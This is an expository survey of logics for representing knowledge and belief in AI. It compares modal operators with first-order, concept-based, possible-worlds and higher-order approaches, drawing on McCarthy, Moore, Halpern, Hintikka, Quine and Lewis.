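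Each operator has rules of inference. An agent knows what it perceives and believes what it knows, and whatever it knows is true. If it knows some formulas at one time, then from that time on it knows everything the calculus can derive from them. The same closure rule holds for belief.

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord use a proof-theoretic semantics for these operators and reject one based on possible worlds. In a proof-theoretic semantics, the rules for reasoning with an operator give its meaning, so a designer can add an operator for a new attitude by writing suitable rules for it.

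Under the present rules, an agent never loses a belief. Suppose r mistakenly believes on Monday that Moe was born in Ohio, and learns on Tuesday that he wasn't. By the closure rule, r still holds Monday's belief on Tuesday, and so believes a contradiction and everything that follows from it. Putting dates inside formulas helps when the world changes, as when Moe loses his job, but not when an agent corrects a mistake. The program in the meeting room would need another rule for giving up beliefs.

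Govindarajulu and Bringsjord wanted to use existing first-order theorem provers and knew of two ways to do so. One is to turn the operators into predicates, which is fast but leads to contradictions like the one about Moe. The other is to write out all the rules of the modal calculus as a first-order theory and reason inside it. They call this accurate but "excruciatingly slow".

This concession matters because, if the slow method is accurate, an extensional system can represent what r knows and doesn't know without contradiction, and the objection to it is practical. They could reply that the first-order prover then serves only as a programming language, and that the logic it runs is still intensional. But they would then be giving up the claim that extensional systems can't represent knowledge consistently.

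Their own method is called shadowing, and Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Peveler (2019), in *On Quantified Modal Theorem Proving for Modeling Ethics*, explain how it works. Before passing formulas to a first-order prover, the program replaces each modal formula with a new symbol that has no internal structure. With p and q as the new symbols, the prover receives these three premises about Moe:

- p
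- ¬q
- Moe = mostResponsible(team)

There is nothing inside p to replace, so line 4 no longer follows. If the prover can't reach its goal, the program applies the modal rules to the original formulas and tries again, until it reaches the goal or the rules produce nothing new. Since whatever r knows is true, line 1 yields Manager(team, mostResponsible(team)), and the prover can then infer that Moe is the manager, which is true and harmless. The program could derive that r knows this only if r also knew that Moe was the most responsible person, and in that case line 2 would be false.

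Govindarajulu and Bringsjord tested the prover on two simulated trolley cases, with about forty formulas each. The prover took about a second in total to check whether the actions were permissible. Govindarajulu and colleagues note that they had no similar system to compare it with, and they left proofs of soundness and completeness to future work. In *Coalescing*, Doligez, Kriener and colleagues (2014) had already proved that a similar way of hiding modal formulas is sound. Their method handles many first-order modal problems.

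Shadowing, as sketched in 2019, can also hide too much. Suppose a robot has the rule "Report anyone whom r knows to be a spy":

∀x(K(r, Spy(x)) → Report(x))

The symbol that replaces K(r, Spy(x)) has no place for x, so the prover can't apply the rule to Moe, even if r knows that Moe is a spy. One could fix this by substituting a name or description for x before replacing the formula with a symbol. But then one has to decide which names and descriptions are allowed, which was Quine's difficulty with Ralph and the shortest spy.

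### Mike and the concept of Mike

McCarthy had avoided the contradiction in 1979 without changing the logic, by using different terms for things and for concepts of them. In his notation, "mike" refers to the man and "Mike" to a concept of him. The function telephone takes a person and gives a number, while Telephone takes a concept of a person and gives a concept of a number. A further function, denot, takes a concept and gives the thing it is a concept of:

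- denot(Mike) = mike
- denot(Telephone(P)) = telephone(denot(P)), for every concept P of a person

The facts about Pat are then:

- know(pat, Telephone(Mike))
- telephone(mary) = telephone(mike)

The second fact implies that Telephone(Mary) and Telephone(Mike) denote the same number. To conclude that Pat knows Mary's number, we would need Telephone(Mary) = Telephone(Mike), which means that the two concepts are the same, and nothing in the story implies this. The inference therefore fails even though equals can still replace equals everywhere in the theory.

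Propositions are objects too. K(P, Q) is the proposition that P knows that Q, and to assert it we apply the predicate "true". The premises about Moe become:

1. true(K(R, Manager(Team, MostResponsible(Team))))
2. ¬true(K(R, Manager(Team, Moe)))
3. moe = mostResponsible(team)

This blocks the step to line 4. Line 3 lets us exchange "moe" and "mostResponsible(team)", but neither occurs in line 1, which contains only terms for concepts and propositions. The step would be valid if knowledge depended only on what the concepts denote. McCarthy has an axiom that says this for the knower but not for what the knower knows, so only the way we describe Pat doesn't matter.

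If r finds out that Moe is the most responsible person, we can add true(K(R, Equal(Moe, MostResponsible(Team)))), where Equal(X, Y) is the proposition that X and Y denote the same thing. Line 4 then follows, given suitable axioms about knowledge. The Rensselaer prover needs the same extra premise, so the two systems give the same result about Moe.

The three premises are consistent, because all of them are true in a small model. The model has one man, Moe, and two concepts of him, each belonging to a different true proposition about who manages the team. In the model, r knows one of these propositions but not the other. This refutes the claim that first-order logic can't represent the story consistently.

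If one of the 2012 encodings lets the known object depend only on the person described, it isn't McCarthy's. Otherwise, its inconsistency must come from something other than the argument about Moe, most likely from assumptions about knowledge like Montague's. The remedy would then be to restrict those assumptions, and Perlis's results show that operators need similar restrictions once the language has an unrestricted truth predicate.

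McCarthy had not given a full set of axioms for his theory, and he thought that plausible ones might lead to Montague's paradoxes. He expected to avoid the paradoxes by restricting the axioms for knowledge about knowledge. *Knowledge and Communication* (Davis 2004) later showed that a rich first-order theory of knowledge can be consistent. In Davis's theory, agents can use quantifiers when they tell each other about events, past and future communications, and what anyone knows.

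Besides concepts, another extensional remedy is to describe objects with relations instead of functions. The thesis *Reasoning about knowledge using extensional logics* takes this approach, which also leaves the logic unchanged. Line 3 would become "MostResponsible(moe, team)", which is not an equation and so does not permit substitution. This handles descriptions, but "Cicero = Tully" is an equation between names and needs further treatment.

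### What concepts cost and what they buy

McCarthy's propositions are objects, so the ordinary "and" can't join them. He needs a function And, with the axiom that Q1 And Q2 is true exactly when Q1 and Q2 are both true, and similar functions for "not", "or" and "implies". Quantifiers are harder. To express the proposition that all Mike's children have his telephone number, he uses a function All and "inner variables", which are constants in the outer logic but act as variables inside propositions. He "reluctantly" uses possible worlds to give the inner variables values, so that he can define when such a proposition is true. The logician Martin Davis suggested a way to avoid possible worlds. If everything has a standard concept, the universal proposition is true when replacing the inner variable with every standard concept in turn always gives a true proposition.

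In return, the theory can express de re claims easily. Let Concept1(n) be a standard concept of the number n. McCarthy writes the two readings of Quine's example about the planets like this, with "nec" for "it is necessary that":

- ¬nec Equal(Number(Planets), Concept1(9))
- nec Equal(Concept1(number(planets)), Concept1(9))

The upper formula means that there need not have been nine planets. The lower one applies "necessarily nine" to the number that there actually are. Both are true on the old count of nine planets, so they don't conflict.

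McCarthy treats Ralph in a similar way. Ralph has two concepts of Ortcutt, and believes that he is a spy under one concept and that he isn't under the other. To say that Ralph believes Ortcutt himself to be a spy, we have to choose which concepts count. We could use a function that picks one concept of each person, or require Ralph to have the belief under every concept he formed when he met Ortcutt. On the stricter second definition, Ralph believes of Ortcutt neither that he is a spy nor that he isn't. The security robot would then have no rule for Ortcutt, and its designer would have to add one. McCarthy conceded that this might be a tenuous analysis of the English sentence, but thought it adequate for predicting what Ralph will do.

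### The debate of 1997 to 2000

In *Modality, Si! Modal Logic, No!*, McCarthy (1997) turned from defending concepts to criticizing modal logic. He admitted he had no proof that modal logic was inadequate for AI, and offered a list of challenges. The logicians Heinrich Wansing and Joseph Halpern defended modal logic. *Debate about the Use of Modal Logic in Knowledge Representation*, from Reasoning about Actions and Change, lists the five contributions that preceded McCarthy's final reply.

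McCarthy complained that people invent new modalities as they need them. His examples were owing money and the obligations that the Bill of Rights places on the US government. He wanted a program to be able to introduce a modality as easily as a predicate. Wansing (1998), in *Modality, Of Course! Modal Logic, Si!*, answered that a new predicate needs axioms too, and may require us to add intensions, actions and events to the objects of the theory.

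Wansing is right that the work of writing axioms is much the same. McCarthy also wanted functions whose values are modalities. Ordinary first-order logic doesn't provide these, because its variables range over objects, not predicates. To get them, he would have had to turn attitudes into objects, as he had done with propositions.

He has a stronger case for generalizing over what people know and believe. His propositions are objects, so an ordinary quantifier can range over everything Pat told Joe, just as it can range over quoted sentences. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord acknowledge that the version of their calculus they used does not allow quantifiers over formulas. They wanted to check whether a robot acts permissibly in every situation, but couldn't express this requirement in the calculus because it represents situations by formulas.

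McCarthy also pointed out that we often combine attitudes, as in "I want him to believe that I know he has lied". Modern calculi can mostly express such combinations. For example, the syntax that Peveler and colleagues give can express "I intend him to believe that I know he has lied". Its desire operator applies only to statements that some condition holds at a time, so McCarthy's sentence would require a small change to the grammar.

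Wansing's second argument was that we shouldn't drop modal logics just because well-known ones can be viewed as fragments of first-order logic. Gödel translated intuitionistic logic, a logic for constructive mathematics, into the modal logic S4. The translation helps us understand intuitionistic logic and shows that its propositional part is decidable, but nobody suggested using S4 instead. This is a good point about why logicians study translations, but it has less force against McCarthy. He wanted a single kind of reasoner for everything a robot knows, and a faithful translation is enough for that. Wansing added that research in modal logic was more active than ever, but that doesn't show whether a robot needs it.

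Ignorance was a harder challenge. McCarthy's favorite example was a puzzle about two numbers from 2 to 99. Mr. S knows their sum and Mr. P knows their product, and they have this conversation:

- Mr. P does not know the numbers.
- Mr. S already knew that Mr. P didn't know them, and doesn't know them either.
- Mr. P now knows the numbers.
- Mr. S now knows them too.

The numbers are 4 and 13. Mr. P has the product 52, so he knows the numbers are either 4 and 13, which add up to 17, or 2 and 26, which add up to 28. If the sum were 28, the numbers could have been 5 and 23 as far as Mr. S knew, and Mr. P would have identified those at once from their product, 115. Mr. S could not then have been sure that Mr. P didn't know the numbers. Since Mr. S was sure, the sum is 17. This reasoning works only if Mr. P knows that Mr. S was told the sum and nothing more.

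Such ignorance is difficult to derive from rules about what agents know. For example, an agent that knew every truth would obey all the rules that Peveler and colleagues give for knowledge, so those rules alone never imply that someone fails to know a truth. In the story about Moe, r's ignorance had to be a premise. McCarthy established ignorance by showing that, for all the agent knows, the answer could be different. He did this in first-order logic, with possible worlds as objects.

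Halpern defended modal logic in *On the Adequacy of Modal Logic* (1999). In his reply, McCarthy posed more challenges and proposed that robots should reason in ZFC, the standard set theory, which can express nearly all of mathematics. In 2000 Halpern answered these challenges using modal predicate logic, which combines modal operators with quantifiers. He also objected that ZFC is highly undecidable, so no procedure can answer every question about what follows from its axioms.

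McCarthy (2000), in *Modality for Robots II*, replied that weaker systems correspond to parts of set theory, and that a reasoner could restrict itself to one of these parts when it suits the problem. He conceded that the theorem provers of the time were not controllable enough for this. He also noted that Halpern's modal predicate logic is highly undecidable too. This is a fair reply, because the decidable modal logics Halpern might have preferred are too weak for the examples in dispute. Translations don't have to be slow, either. *Solving Quantified Modal Logic Problems by Translation to Classical Logics* (2022) found that provers that translated modal problems into classical higher-order logic together proved 1.1% more theorems and disproved 45.0% more conjectures than provers built for modal logic.

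Halpern also saw no use for concepts of numbers in addition to the numbers themselves. McCarthy compared this to leaving zero out of arithmetic because one can't count what isn't there. A better reply is Haas's example of a person who knows Mary's telephone number only as six times thirty-one squared. To predict whether this person can dial the number, we have to specify how they think of it, not only which number it is.

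Finally, Halpern doubted that robots needed to reason in formal logic, since people rarely do so when deciding how to act. He thought logic was useful mainly to robot designers. McCarthy answered that a robot with human-level intelligence must be able to use whatever its designers find useful. This disagreement matters less for specifications, because designers write them. A designer can state in logic what a robot should believe even if the robot doesn't use logic to form its beliefs.

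### Turning formulas into terms

A decade later, some still held that first-order logic is enough. Hayes (2010) said in a conference keynote, "First-order logic is all the logic you need", and listed modal logic among the extensions that are rarely necessary. Others have tried to combine the two approaches.

Majkić (2025), in *Intensional FOL over Belnap's Billatice for Strong-AI Robotics*, proposes a language for robots that adds one device to first-order logic. Angle brackets around a formula turn it into a term for a proposition or concept, so "r knows that Moe is the manager" becomes:

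Knows(r, ⟨Manager(team, Moe)⟩)

"Knows" is an ordinary predicate here, and concepts belong to the same domain as people and teams. If the formula in the brackets has variables, the notation shows which of them a quantifier outside the brackets can bind. The language can therefore express the difference between knowing who the manager is and knowing only that there is one.

Majkić also uses four truth values: true, false, unknown and inconsistent. Basic facts start out as unknown, so a robot with no record of Moe's job doesn't conclude that he has no job. The value "inconsistent" is meant to let the robot handle contradictory information and paradoxes like the liar. But "unknown" describes the robot's own lack of information, so the robot still needs the predicate "Knows" to record that Pat doesn't know something the robot does.

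Majkić's brackets are more convenient than McCarthy's functions because a designer can use the ordinary "and" and "all" inside them. However, the brackets are an intensional context. Replacing "Moe is the manager" with "Mary has the same telephone number as Mike" inside them gives a term for a different proposition, even if both sentences are true. McCarthy's language is extensional in its grammar because he builds every proposition by applying functions to objects.

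### When are two concepts the same?

McCarthy did not say what concepts are. He wrote that the reader might be "nervous about what is meant by concept" and would have to remain nervous. He appealed to Carnap's tolerance about ontology, and wanted a structure that a program could use to reason about who knows what.

McCarthy's logic includes identity, so any two concepts in it are either the same or different, and he had to face Quine's question about when propositions are the same. For example, is Not(Not(Q)) the same proposition as Q, or a different one that is true in the same cases? If logically equivalent propositions are identical, the theory works well for necessity but not for knowledge, as Carnap had recognized. Once propositions contain quantifiers, it also becomes undecidable whether two expressions stand for the same one. If we distinguish propositions more finely, we need extra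 axioms to connect them. McCarthy observed that any rule would do as long as it never identifies a true proposition with a false one. He doubted that English usage or usefulness in AI would single out the best rule, and recommended studying the alternatives.

Quine would have taken this freedom as a sign that there was no fact about when two concepts are the same. McCarthy had a possible answer, which was to identify concepts with expressions in an abstract language. Such a language specifies how expressions are built from parts but not how they are written, and its designer can stipulate that Equal(X, Y) and Equal(Y, X) are one expression. Concepts would then be no more mysterious than formulas. But this brings the theory close to the view that beliefs are relations to sentences, and the designer still has to choose which expressions count as the same.

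The Rensselaer calculus avoids this choice because it does not quantify over concepts or propositions. Its designers would face the same choice if they let it quantify over formulas.

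## Can possible worlds replace modal operators?

Halpern and McCarthy disagreed about modal operators, but both relied on possible worlds. Halpern's operators get their meaning from worlds, and McCarthy quantified over worlds to prove that an agent didn't know something. A designer might therefore drop the operators and talk about the worlds directly in ordinary first-order logic.

The idea of analyzing belief with possible worlds comes from Hintikka's work in the 1960s. Carnap's necessity operator covers every state-description, so it can't express what one person believes. Hintikka used an accessibility relation, which links a world x to the worlds compatible with everything the agent believes at x. On his analysis, an agent believes p at x if and only if p is true at every world accessible from x. If p is true at some of these worlds and false at others, the agent has no opinion about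 p.

Knowledge works the same way, with a relation that links x to the worlds compatible with what the agent knows. Saul Kripke proved that several rival systems of modal logic differ only in the conditions they place on accessibility. Let R(x, y) mean that y is accessible from x:

| Condition, for all worlds x, y and z | Principle about the agent |
|---|---|
| R(x, x) | Whatever the agent knows is true |
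| If R(x, y) and R(y, z), then R(x, z) | If the agent knows p, it knows that it knows p |
| If R(x, y) and R(x, z), then R(z, y) | If the agent doesn't know p, it knows that it doesn't know p |
| For each x there is some y with R(x, y) | The agent's beliefs don't contradict each other |

The third row illustrates how a condition yields a principle. Suppose the agent doesn't know p at x. Then p is false at some world y accessible from x. The condition makes y accessible from every world z that is accessible from x, so the agent doesn't know p at any such z. Therefore, the agent knows at x that it doesn't know p.

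The third principle is doubtful for people. Someone who is sure of a wrong telephone number doesn't know the number, but he thinks he does. The AI researcher Robert Moore included the third condition in 1977, according to course notes from the University at Buffalo (2003), but his fuller account has only the first two. For belief, the first condition must also be dropped, since beliefs can be false.

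### From operators to quantifiers

The standard translation turns this analysis into a procedure for removing operators. We add a place for the agent to the relation, so that R(pat, x, y) means that y is accessible for Pat from x, and we treat each basic sentence p as a predicate P of worlds:

- p at x becomes P(x).
- "Not A" at x becomes "not (A at x)", and the other truth functions work the same way.
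- "a believes A" at x becomes ∀y(R(a, x, y) → A at y).

Nested beliefs need only repeated use of the last rule. "Pat believes that Mary believes p" becomes:

∀y(R(pat, x, y) → ∀z(R(mary, y, z) → P(z)))

This formula passes every substitution test because it is an ordinary first-order formula. "Mike is home" and "Mary is home" become predicates of worlds, and the extension of each predicate is what Carnap called the sentence's intension. Both sentences may be true, but the predicates have different extensions if there is a world where only one of the two people is home.

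Two worlds are enough for the telephone puzzle. Suppose both are compatible with what Pat knows, and w₀ is the actual one:

| World | telephone(mike, w) | telephone(mary, w) |
|---|---|---|
| w₀ | 333-3333 | 333-3333 |
| w₁ | 333-3333 | 444-4444 |

Moore (1980), in *Reasoning About Knowledge and Action*, follows Hintikka in taking "Pat knows Mike's number" to mean that there is a number that Pat knows to be Mike's:

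∃n∀y(R(pat, w₀, y) → telephone(mike, y) = n)

This formula is true because Mike's number is 333-3333 in both worlds. The same formula with "mary" is false because Mary's number differs between them. The equation telephone(mary, w₀) = telephone(mike, w₀) is true, but it doesn't justify replacing "mike" with "mary", because it covers only w₀ and the formula about Pat's knowledge covers every accessible world. If Pat learned that Mike and Mary share a line, w₁ would no longer be accessible, and he would know Mary's number.

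The order of the quantifiers now distinguishes de re from de dicto. With ∀y in front of ∃n, the formula means that Mary has some number in every accessible world, so Pat knows that she has a number but may not know which number it is. In Moore's own example, John is repairing a radio and knows of a particular transistor that it is burned out. He need not know that it is a transistor, since he may only have noticed smoke coming from it.

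We can infer that John knows Bill's number from "John knows that Bill's number is 321-1234", but not from "John knows that Bill's number is the same as Mary's". Moore explains that "321-1234" is a standard name, which stands for the same thing in every possible world. "Six times thirty-one squared" also passes that test, which is why Haas thought possible worlds were too coarse for predicting who can dial a number.

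Ralph's case is harder. In every world compatible with his beliefs, the man in the brown hat and the man at the beach are two different people. To decide whether Ralph believes Ortcutt himself to be a spy, we have to say which man in those worlds is Ortcutt. The logic can express the belief as a formula, but it doesn't determine which man that is. This problem is close to Quine's question about when exportation is allowed.

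### Safes and litmus paper

McCarthy tried modal operators before he turned to possible worlds. In *Modal Knowledge Axioms and Their Translation to First Order Logic* (1981), he recalled that he devised modal axioms for knowledge around 1960 but didn't publish them because he couldn't use them to prove that someone didn't know something. Masahiko Sato later gave the system a possible-worlds semantics, which made such proofs possible in some cases.

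Moore wanted a program that could plan when it lacked information. Dialing the right combination opens a safe, and anyone with normal abilities can physically dial it, but a person who doesn't know it can't open the safe that way. A planning program has to detect this and search for a way to find out the combination.

He first considered giving the program a separate database for each person's knowledge, an idea he had once favored. This works for "John knows P", but "John knows Q or John knows P" needs two alternative databases, and adding "John knows R, or John knows S, or John knows T" raises the number to six. Ignorance is harder to represent, because leaving P out of John's database means only that the program has no information about whether John knows it. A third value, "undefined", can record that John doesn't know whether P is true, but not that John doesn't know whether Bill knows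 P, because the database has no entry for "Bill knows P" to mark as undefined.

Moore also rejected the obvious alternative of adding the axioms of modal logic to a theorem prover. The axioms applied to their own results, so the prover could generate new subgoals forever without looking at any facts about the problem. With worlds, the prover can use its ordinary methods, and proofs of ignorance become simple. Suppose that John knows "if P then Q" but doesn't know Q. Then:

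1. There is an accessible world where Q is false.
2. "If P then Q" is true there, because it is true at every accessible world.
3. So P is false there, and John doesn't know P.

Moore's theory keeps modal formulas as terms, and a predicate T relates each formula to the worlds where it is true. By one axiom, T(x, Know(a, p)) holds exactly when T(y, p) holds for every world y that is accessible for agent a from world x. The rules for translating modal formulas into statements about worlds are therefore axioms of the theory. The theory also has variables for formulas, so it can express "Joe knows everything Pat told him". T is not part of the language that the terms belong to, which prevents the liar paradox but also means that Joe can't have beliefs that involve T.

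Moore connected knowledge with action by treating worlds as momentary situations that actions turn into other situations. John can open the safe if it has the same combination in every situation compatible with what he knows. The same principle explains why calling someone requires knowing their number, so the programmer doesn't have to write a separate rule for each kind of action.

Dipping litmus paper in a solution is an example of an action that produces knowledge. At first John doesn't know whether the solution is acid or alkaline, so situations of both kinds are accessible. Dipping the paper leads from each acid situation to one where the paper is red, and from each alkaline situation to one where it is blue. When John sees red, the situations with blue paper stop being accessible. In all the others the solution is acid, so he knows that it is acid. If he didn't know how litmus works,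 there would also be an accessible situation where the solution is alkaline and the paper is red, and he wouldn't know from seeing red that the solution is acid. The program can infer that dipping litmus paper is a test for acid without being told.

Scherl and Levesque (2003), in *Knowledge, action, and the frame problem*, put this into the situation calculus, McCarthy's first-order notation for actions, in which do(e, s) is the situation that results from doing e in s. The frame problem is the problem of specifying what an action leaves unchanged without listing it all. For one agent, and leaving out the conditions under which an action is possible, their axiom for knowledge is:

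R(do(e, s), t) ↔ ∃s′(t = do(e, s′) ∧ R(s, s′) ∧ s′ agrees with s about whatever e senses)

So after an action, the agent considers possible exactly the results of doing that action in the situations it considered possible before, except those that conflict with what it has just sensed. If the action neither changes nor senses the safe's combination, the agent knows the combination afterwards if and only if it knew it before, and no further axioms about remembering are needed to ensure this.

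Moore couldn't express one notion, what an agent can do, as a relation between worlds. An agent may be able to achieve something by "dialing 11L-22R-33L" but not by "dialing the combination of the safe", although these describe the same action. If the description covers several steps, the agent need not know what each step is until it is time to take it. Any single statement about ability has a counterpart in terms of worlds, but Moore could define the general notion only through the modal language. He concluded that the modal language was better for stating problems, and compared it to a high-level programming language and the language of worlds to assembly language.

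Moore's theory was still extensional, because it treated descriptions of actions as data. Lespérance, Levesque and colleagues (2000) later developed an account of ability in an extended situation calculus. This suggests that Moore's difficulty came from his framework and not from extensional language in general.

### What the translation proves

In every model, a modal formula and its standard translation are true at the same worlds. One modal formula therefore follows from others if and only if its translation follows from theirs in first-order logic. The standard logics of belief don't require modal operators, if requiring them means that some fact can't be stated without them.

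The translation does not define belief. We explained R(pat, x, y) by calling y compatible with what Pat believes at x, so anyone who doesn't already understand "believes" won't understand R. In a first-order specification, R is a primitive predicate about the mind, like McCarthy's "know". The translation also keeps any faults of Hintikka's analysis, such as the implication that agents believe everything that follows from their beliefs. Moore treated this only as a plausible default, which a program should retract if it has contrary evidence.

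The language of worlds can also express things that the operators can't. If we take a proposition to be a set of worlds, then "Everything Pat believes is true" becomes, at x:

R(pat, x, x)

This works because x is compatible with Pat's beliefs exactly when none of them is false at x. Similarly, "Joe believes everything Pat believes" becomes ∀y(R(joe, x, y) → R(pat, x, y)). Both sentences generalize over beliefs, which an operator alone cannot do.

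Two models in which p is true everywhere show that the operator can't express the first sentence. One has a single world, accessible from itself. The other has an endless row of worlds w₁, w₂, w₃, ..., and only the next world is accessible from each one. Every formula built from p, truth functions and "Pat believes that" has the same truth value at the single world as at w₁. But R(pat, x, x) is true of the single world and false of w₁.

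This kind of comparison relies on a bisimulation, which pairs worlds in two models so that paired worlds agree on the basic sentences and, whenever a world is accessible from one of them, a world paired with it is accessible from the other. In the example, we pair the single world with every world in the row. The logician Johan van Benthem proved in the 1970s that a first-order formula about a world is equivalent to a translated modal formula if and only if it never distinguishes worlds that a bisimulation pairs.

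A designer can use the theorem to see what a chosen language cannot express. If the specification is only about what Pat believes, what he believes about his beliefs, and so on, modal operators are enough. To compare Joe's beliefs with Pat's in general, the designer needs possible worlds or some further device.

### Where first-order logic runs out

Something is common knowledge in a group if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. In terms of possible worlds, p is common knowledge at world x if p is true at every world reachable from x in any finite number of steps, each along some member's accessibility relation. First-order logic can express "reachable in n steps" for any fixed n, but not "reachable in some finite number of steps".

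The proof uses compactness, the fact that a set of first-order sentences has a model if every finite part of it does. Suppose that a formula C(x, y) did mean that y is reachable from x in finitely many steps. Take names c and d for two worlds, and consider the infinite list:

- C(c, d)
- d can't be reached from c in 0 steps
- d can't be reached from c in 1 step
- d can't be reached from c in 2 steps, and so on

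Any finite part of the list has a model, in which d is more steps away than that part rules out. By compactness, the whole list has a model. In that model, d is reachable in finitely many steps but not in any particular number of steps. This is impossible, so there is no such formula.

For the same reason, first-order logic cannot express some conditions on the accessibility relation R. Logicians who read □ as "it is provable that" use Löb's principle, □(□p → p) → □p. The principle holds for every choice of p exactly when R is transitive and no endless chain of R-steps starts from any world. "Every choice of p" quantifies over sets of worlds, and in this case no first-order condition on R is equivalent to the principle holding for every p.

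These results show that first-order quantification over worlds is not enough for common knowledge, but they don't show that we need modal operators. We can define "reachable in finitely many steps" in set theory or second-order logic, both of which are extensional. World y is reachable from world x if y belongs to every set that contains x and every world accessible from the set's members. A designer who wants common knowledge has to use a stronger extensional language or add an operator for it.

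The operator has a practical advantage, because a program can decide whether any formula of propositional modal logic is valid, while no program can do this for every first-order formula. The modal problem is decidable because a formula that is true at some world in some model is also true at some world in a finite model whose size we can bound in advance. In 1977 Richard Ladner proved that the problem for basic modal logic is PSPACE-complete, which means roughly that the memory needed grows polynomially with the length of the formula, though the time may grow exponentially. Halpern and Yoram Moses found the same for knowledge with several agents. Adding an operator for common knowledge raises the worst case to exponential time, but the problem remains decidable.

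The advantage comes from the modal language's restrictions. The translation of a modal formula needs only two variables for worlds, and its quantifiers range only over accessible worlds. Logicians later found larger decidable fragments of first-order logic that share one or the other of these features. A first-order prover could therefore apply the same fast method to translated formulas, as long as it could identify them. With a modal operator, the grammar guarantees that every formula has a translation of this restricted form. The guarantee disappears once we add unrestricted quantifiers over people and telephone numbers, because the modal language then includes all of first-order logic.

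### Operators as defined functions

Higher-order logic lets us keep the look of the operators in an extensional language. In addition to objects, it has variables for functions and sets. Christoph Benzmüller and Lawrence Paulson used it to treat a proposition as a function φ from worlds to truth values, which is Carnap's idea taken literally. "Believes" then needs only a definition:

Bel(a, φ) = λx. ∀y(R(a, x, y) → φ(y))

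The λx turns what follows it into a function of x, so Bel takes an agent and a proposition and returns a proposition. A specification can contain Bel(pat, Bel(mary, p)), which looks like a modal formula, but the prover unfolds the definition and reasons about worlds. The specification can also express "Joe believes everything Pat told him", because φ is a variable. Substitution is safe because two propositions are equal only if they agree at every world, not just the actual one.

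The provers that did better on modal problems than provers built for modal logic used this technique. Benzmüller and Bruno Woltzenlogel Paleo also used it to check Gödel's argument for the existence of God, and an automatic prover derived a contradiction from the axioms in Gödel's own manuscript. Dana Scott's later version of the axioms was consistent.

The definition of Bel is a shallow embedding, because it replaces each modal formula with its meaning. In a deep embedding, as in Moore's theory, formulas are data and a separate definition specifies where they are true. Deep embeddings are better for proving things about the modal language itself, but shallow ones are usually easier to automate. In 2025 Benzmüller used a simple propositional modal logic to show how to set up both in one system and have the computer prove that they agree. A designer can then check that the defined operator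 behaves as the modal logic prescribes. However, higher-order logic has no general decision procedure, so a proof search may never end.

### What are the worlds?

So far, the worlds have only been points in a model. Moore thought AI needed nothing more, just as an electrical engineer can calculate with imaginary numbers without believing that they exist. Philosophers wanted to know what the worlds are, because defining "world" using the word "possible" would bring back the modal vocabulary that the translation removed.

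In *Propositional Objects*, Quine (1968) tried constructing possible worlds from numbers. Four real numbers locate a point in space and time. If the physical facts consist in which points contain matter, a set of such quadruples describes one distribution of matter. Because the choice of coordinates is arbitrary, Quine grouped together the sets that differ only in that choice and counted each group as a world. A world is then a mathematical object that can be defined without the word "possible".

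Quine applied this to a cat that is running from a dog and wants to get onto a roof. According to Lewis (1979), in *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, Quine first considered treating what the cat wants as the set of all worlds in which it is on the roof, and what it fears as the set of all worlds in which the dog has caught it. But some worlds contain many similar cats, one safe on a roof and another in a dog's jaws. We can't tell which set these worlds belong to until we know which cat is the one we started with.

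Quine's solution was to add a center to each world, a point in space and time that marks whose situation is in question. He placed it in the cat's pineal gland. The cat wants the centered worlds whose center is in a cat on a roof, and fears those whose center is in a cat in a dog's jaws. A world with many cats appears in both sets, but with different centers. Quine did not keep the theory. Lewis reports that he finally took the objects of primitive attitudes to be patterns of stimulation and those of more sophisticated attitudes to be linguistic.

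Lewis argued that all beliefs and desires need centers. He imagined two gods who know every fact about their world. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Neither knows which of the two he is. They already know which world is actual, so they must lack some other kind of knowledge. Lewis concluded that to believe something is to ascribe a property to oneself, such as living on the tallest mountain, and that desires are also for properties.

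The same is true of two identical robots that each want to recharge. In a world where exactly one of them gets to the charger, whether the robot we are describing has what it wants depends on which robot is the center. Ninan notes in *Self-Location and Other-Location* that even Robert Stalnaker, the main defender of worlds without centers, came to accept a version of the centered theory. Adding centers takes only a small formal change. The points in the model become pairs of a world and an individual in it, and the translation works as before.

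For Lewis, Ralph believes of Ortcutt that he is a spy if Ralph bears some suitable relation to Ortcutt alone and believes himself to bear it to exactly one thing, which is a spy. Having glimpsed someone in a brown hat is suitable, but a description such as "the shortest spy" is not. Lewis admitted that nobody could say precisely which relations are suitable, and that the answer varies with context.

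Lewis took other worlds to be concrete universes like our own. This keeps the theory extensional, as Menzel observed, but few people would accept countless concrete worlds for the sake of a theory of belief. Lewis, for his part, objected to Quine's abstract worlds. Exactly one of Quine's distributions represents the concrete universe. Since the theory says there is only one concrete universe, that distribution is special from the standpoint of every world, and it seems to be a necessary truth that things are as they are. This is a problem for anyone who wants to account for contingency, though Quine had less reason to worry because he didn't accept necessity apart from language.

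A more pressing problem for Quine's worlds is that a list of occupied points doesn't identify which points make up a cat. To find the worlds in which a cat is on a roof, we need a rule for identifying cats and roofs from distributions of matter, and nobody has written one. The scheme also can't represent beliefs about ghosts if ghosts are not made of matter.

Arthur Prior and Kit Fine, by contrast, held that we understand "possibly" first and should construct worlds from it, for instance by treating a world as a possible proposition that settles every question. The standard translation doesn't show whether they or Lewis are right, because it holds whether possibility or worlds come first. A designer can therefore use worlds in a specification without settling the dispute, provided the designer has some way to say which points belong in the model.

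### Worlds as states of a machine

*Reasoning About Knowledge*, a 1995 textbook by Ronald Fagin, Joseph Halpern, Yoram Moses and Moshe Vardi, offers a way to define knowledge using possible worlds. Each agent has a local state, which contains all the information available to it, such as the contents of a computer's memory. A global state combines the local states of all the agents with the state of the environment at one moment. A run assigns a global state to each moment, and an interpreted system is built from a set of runs. An agent knows p at a point, meaning a moment in a run, if p is true at every point in the system where the agent has the same local state.

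Suppose that a robot has a sensor that reads 1 if anyone is in Mike and Mary's house and 0 otherwise. The reading is the robot's entire local state. Ignoring time, there are four global states:

| Global state | Mike is home | Mary is home | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| g₁ | yes | yes | 1 |
| g₂ | yes | no | 1 |
| g₃ | no | yes | 1 |
| g₄ | no | no | 0 |

At g₁ the reading is 1, so the robot can't distinguish g₁, g₂ and g₃. Somebody is home in all three, so the robot knows that somebody is home. It doesn't know that Mike is home, because he is out in g₃. At g₄ it knows that nobody is home.

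Now let Mike's local state be whether he is home. At g₁ he can't distinguish g₁ from g₂. The reading is 1 in both, so he knows that the robot knows that somebody is home. But the robot doesn't know that Mike knows somebody is home, because for all it knows the state is g₃, where Mike is out and can't rule out g₄. So at g₁ both know that somebody is home, but it isn't common knowledge.

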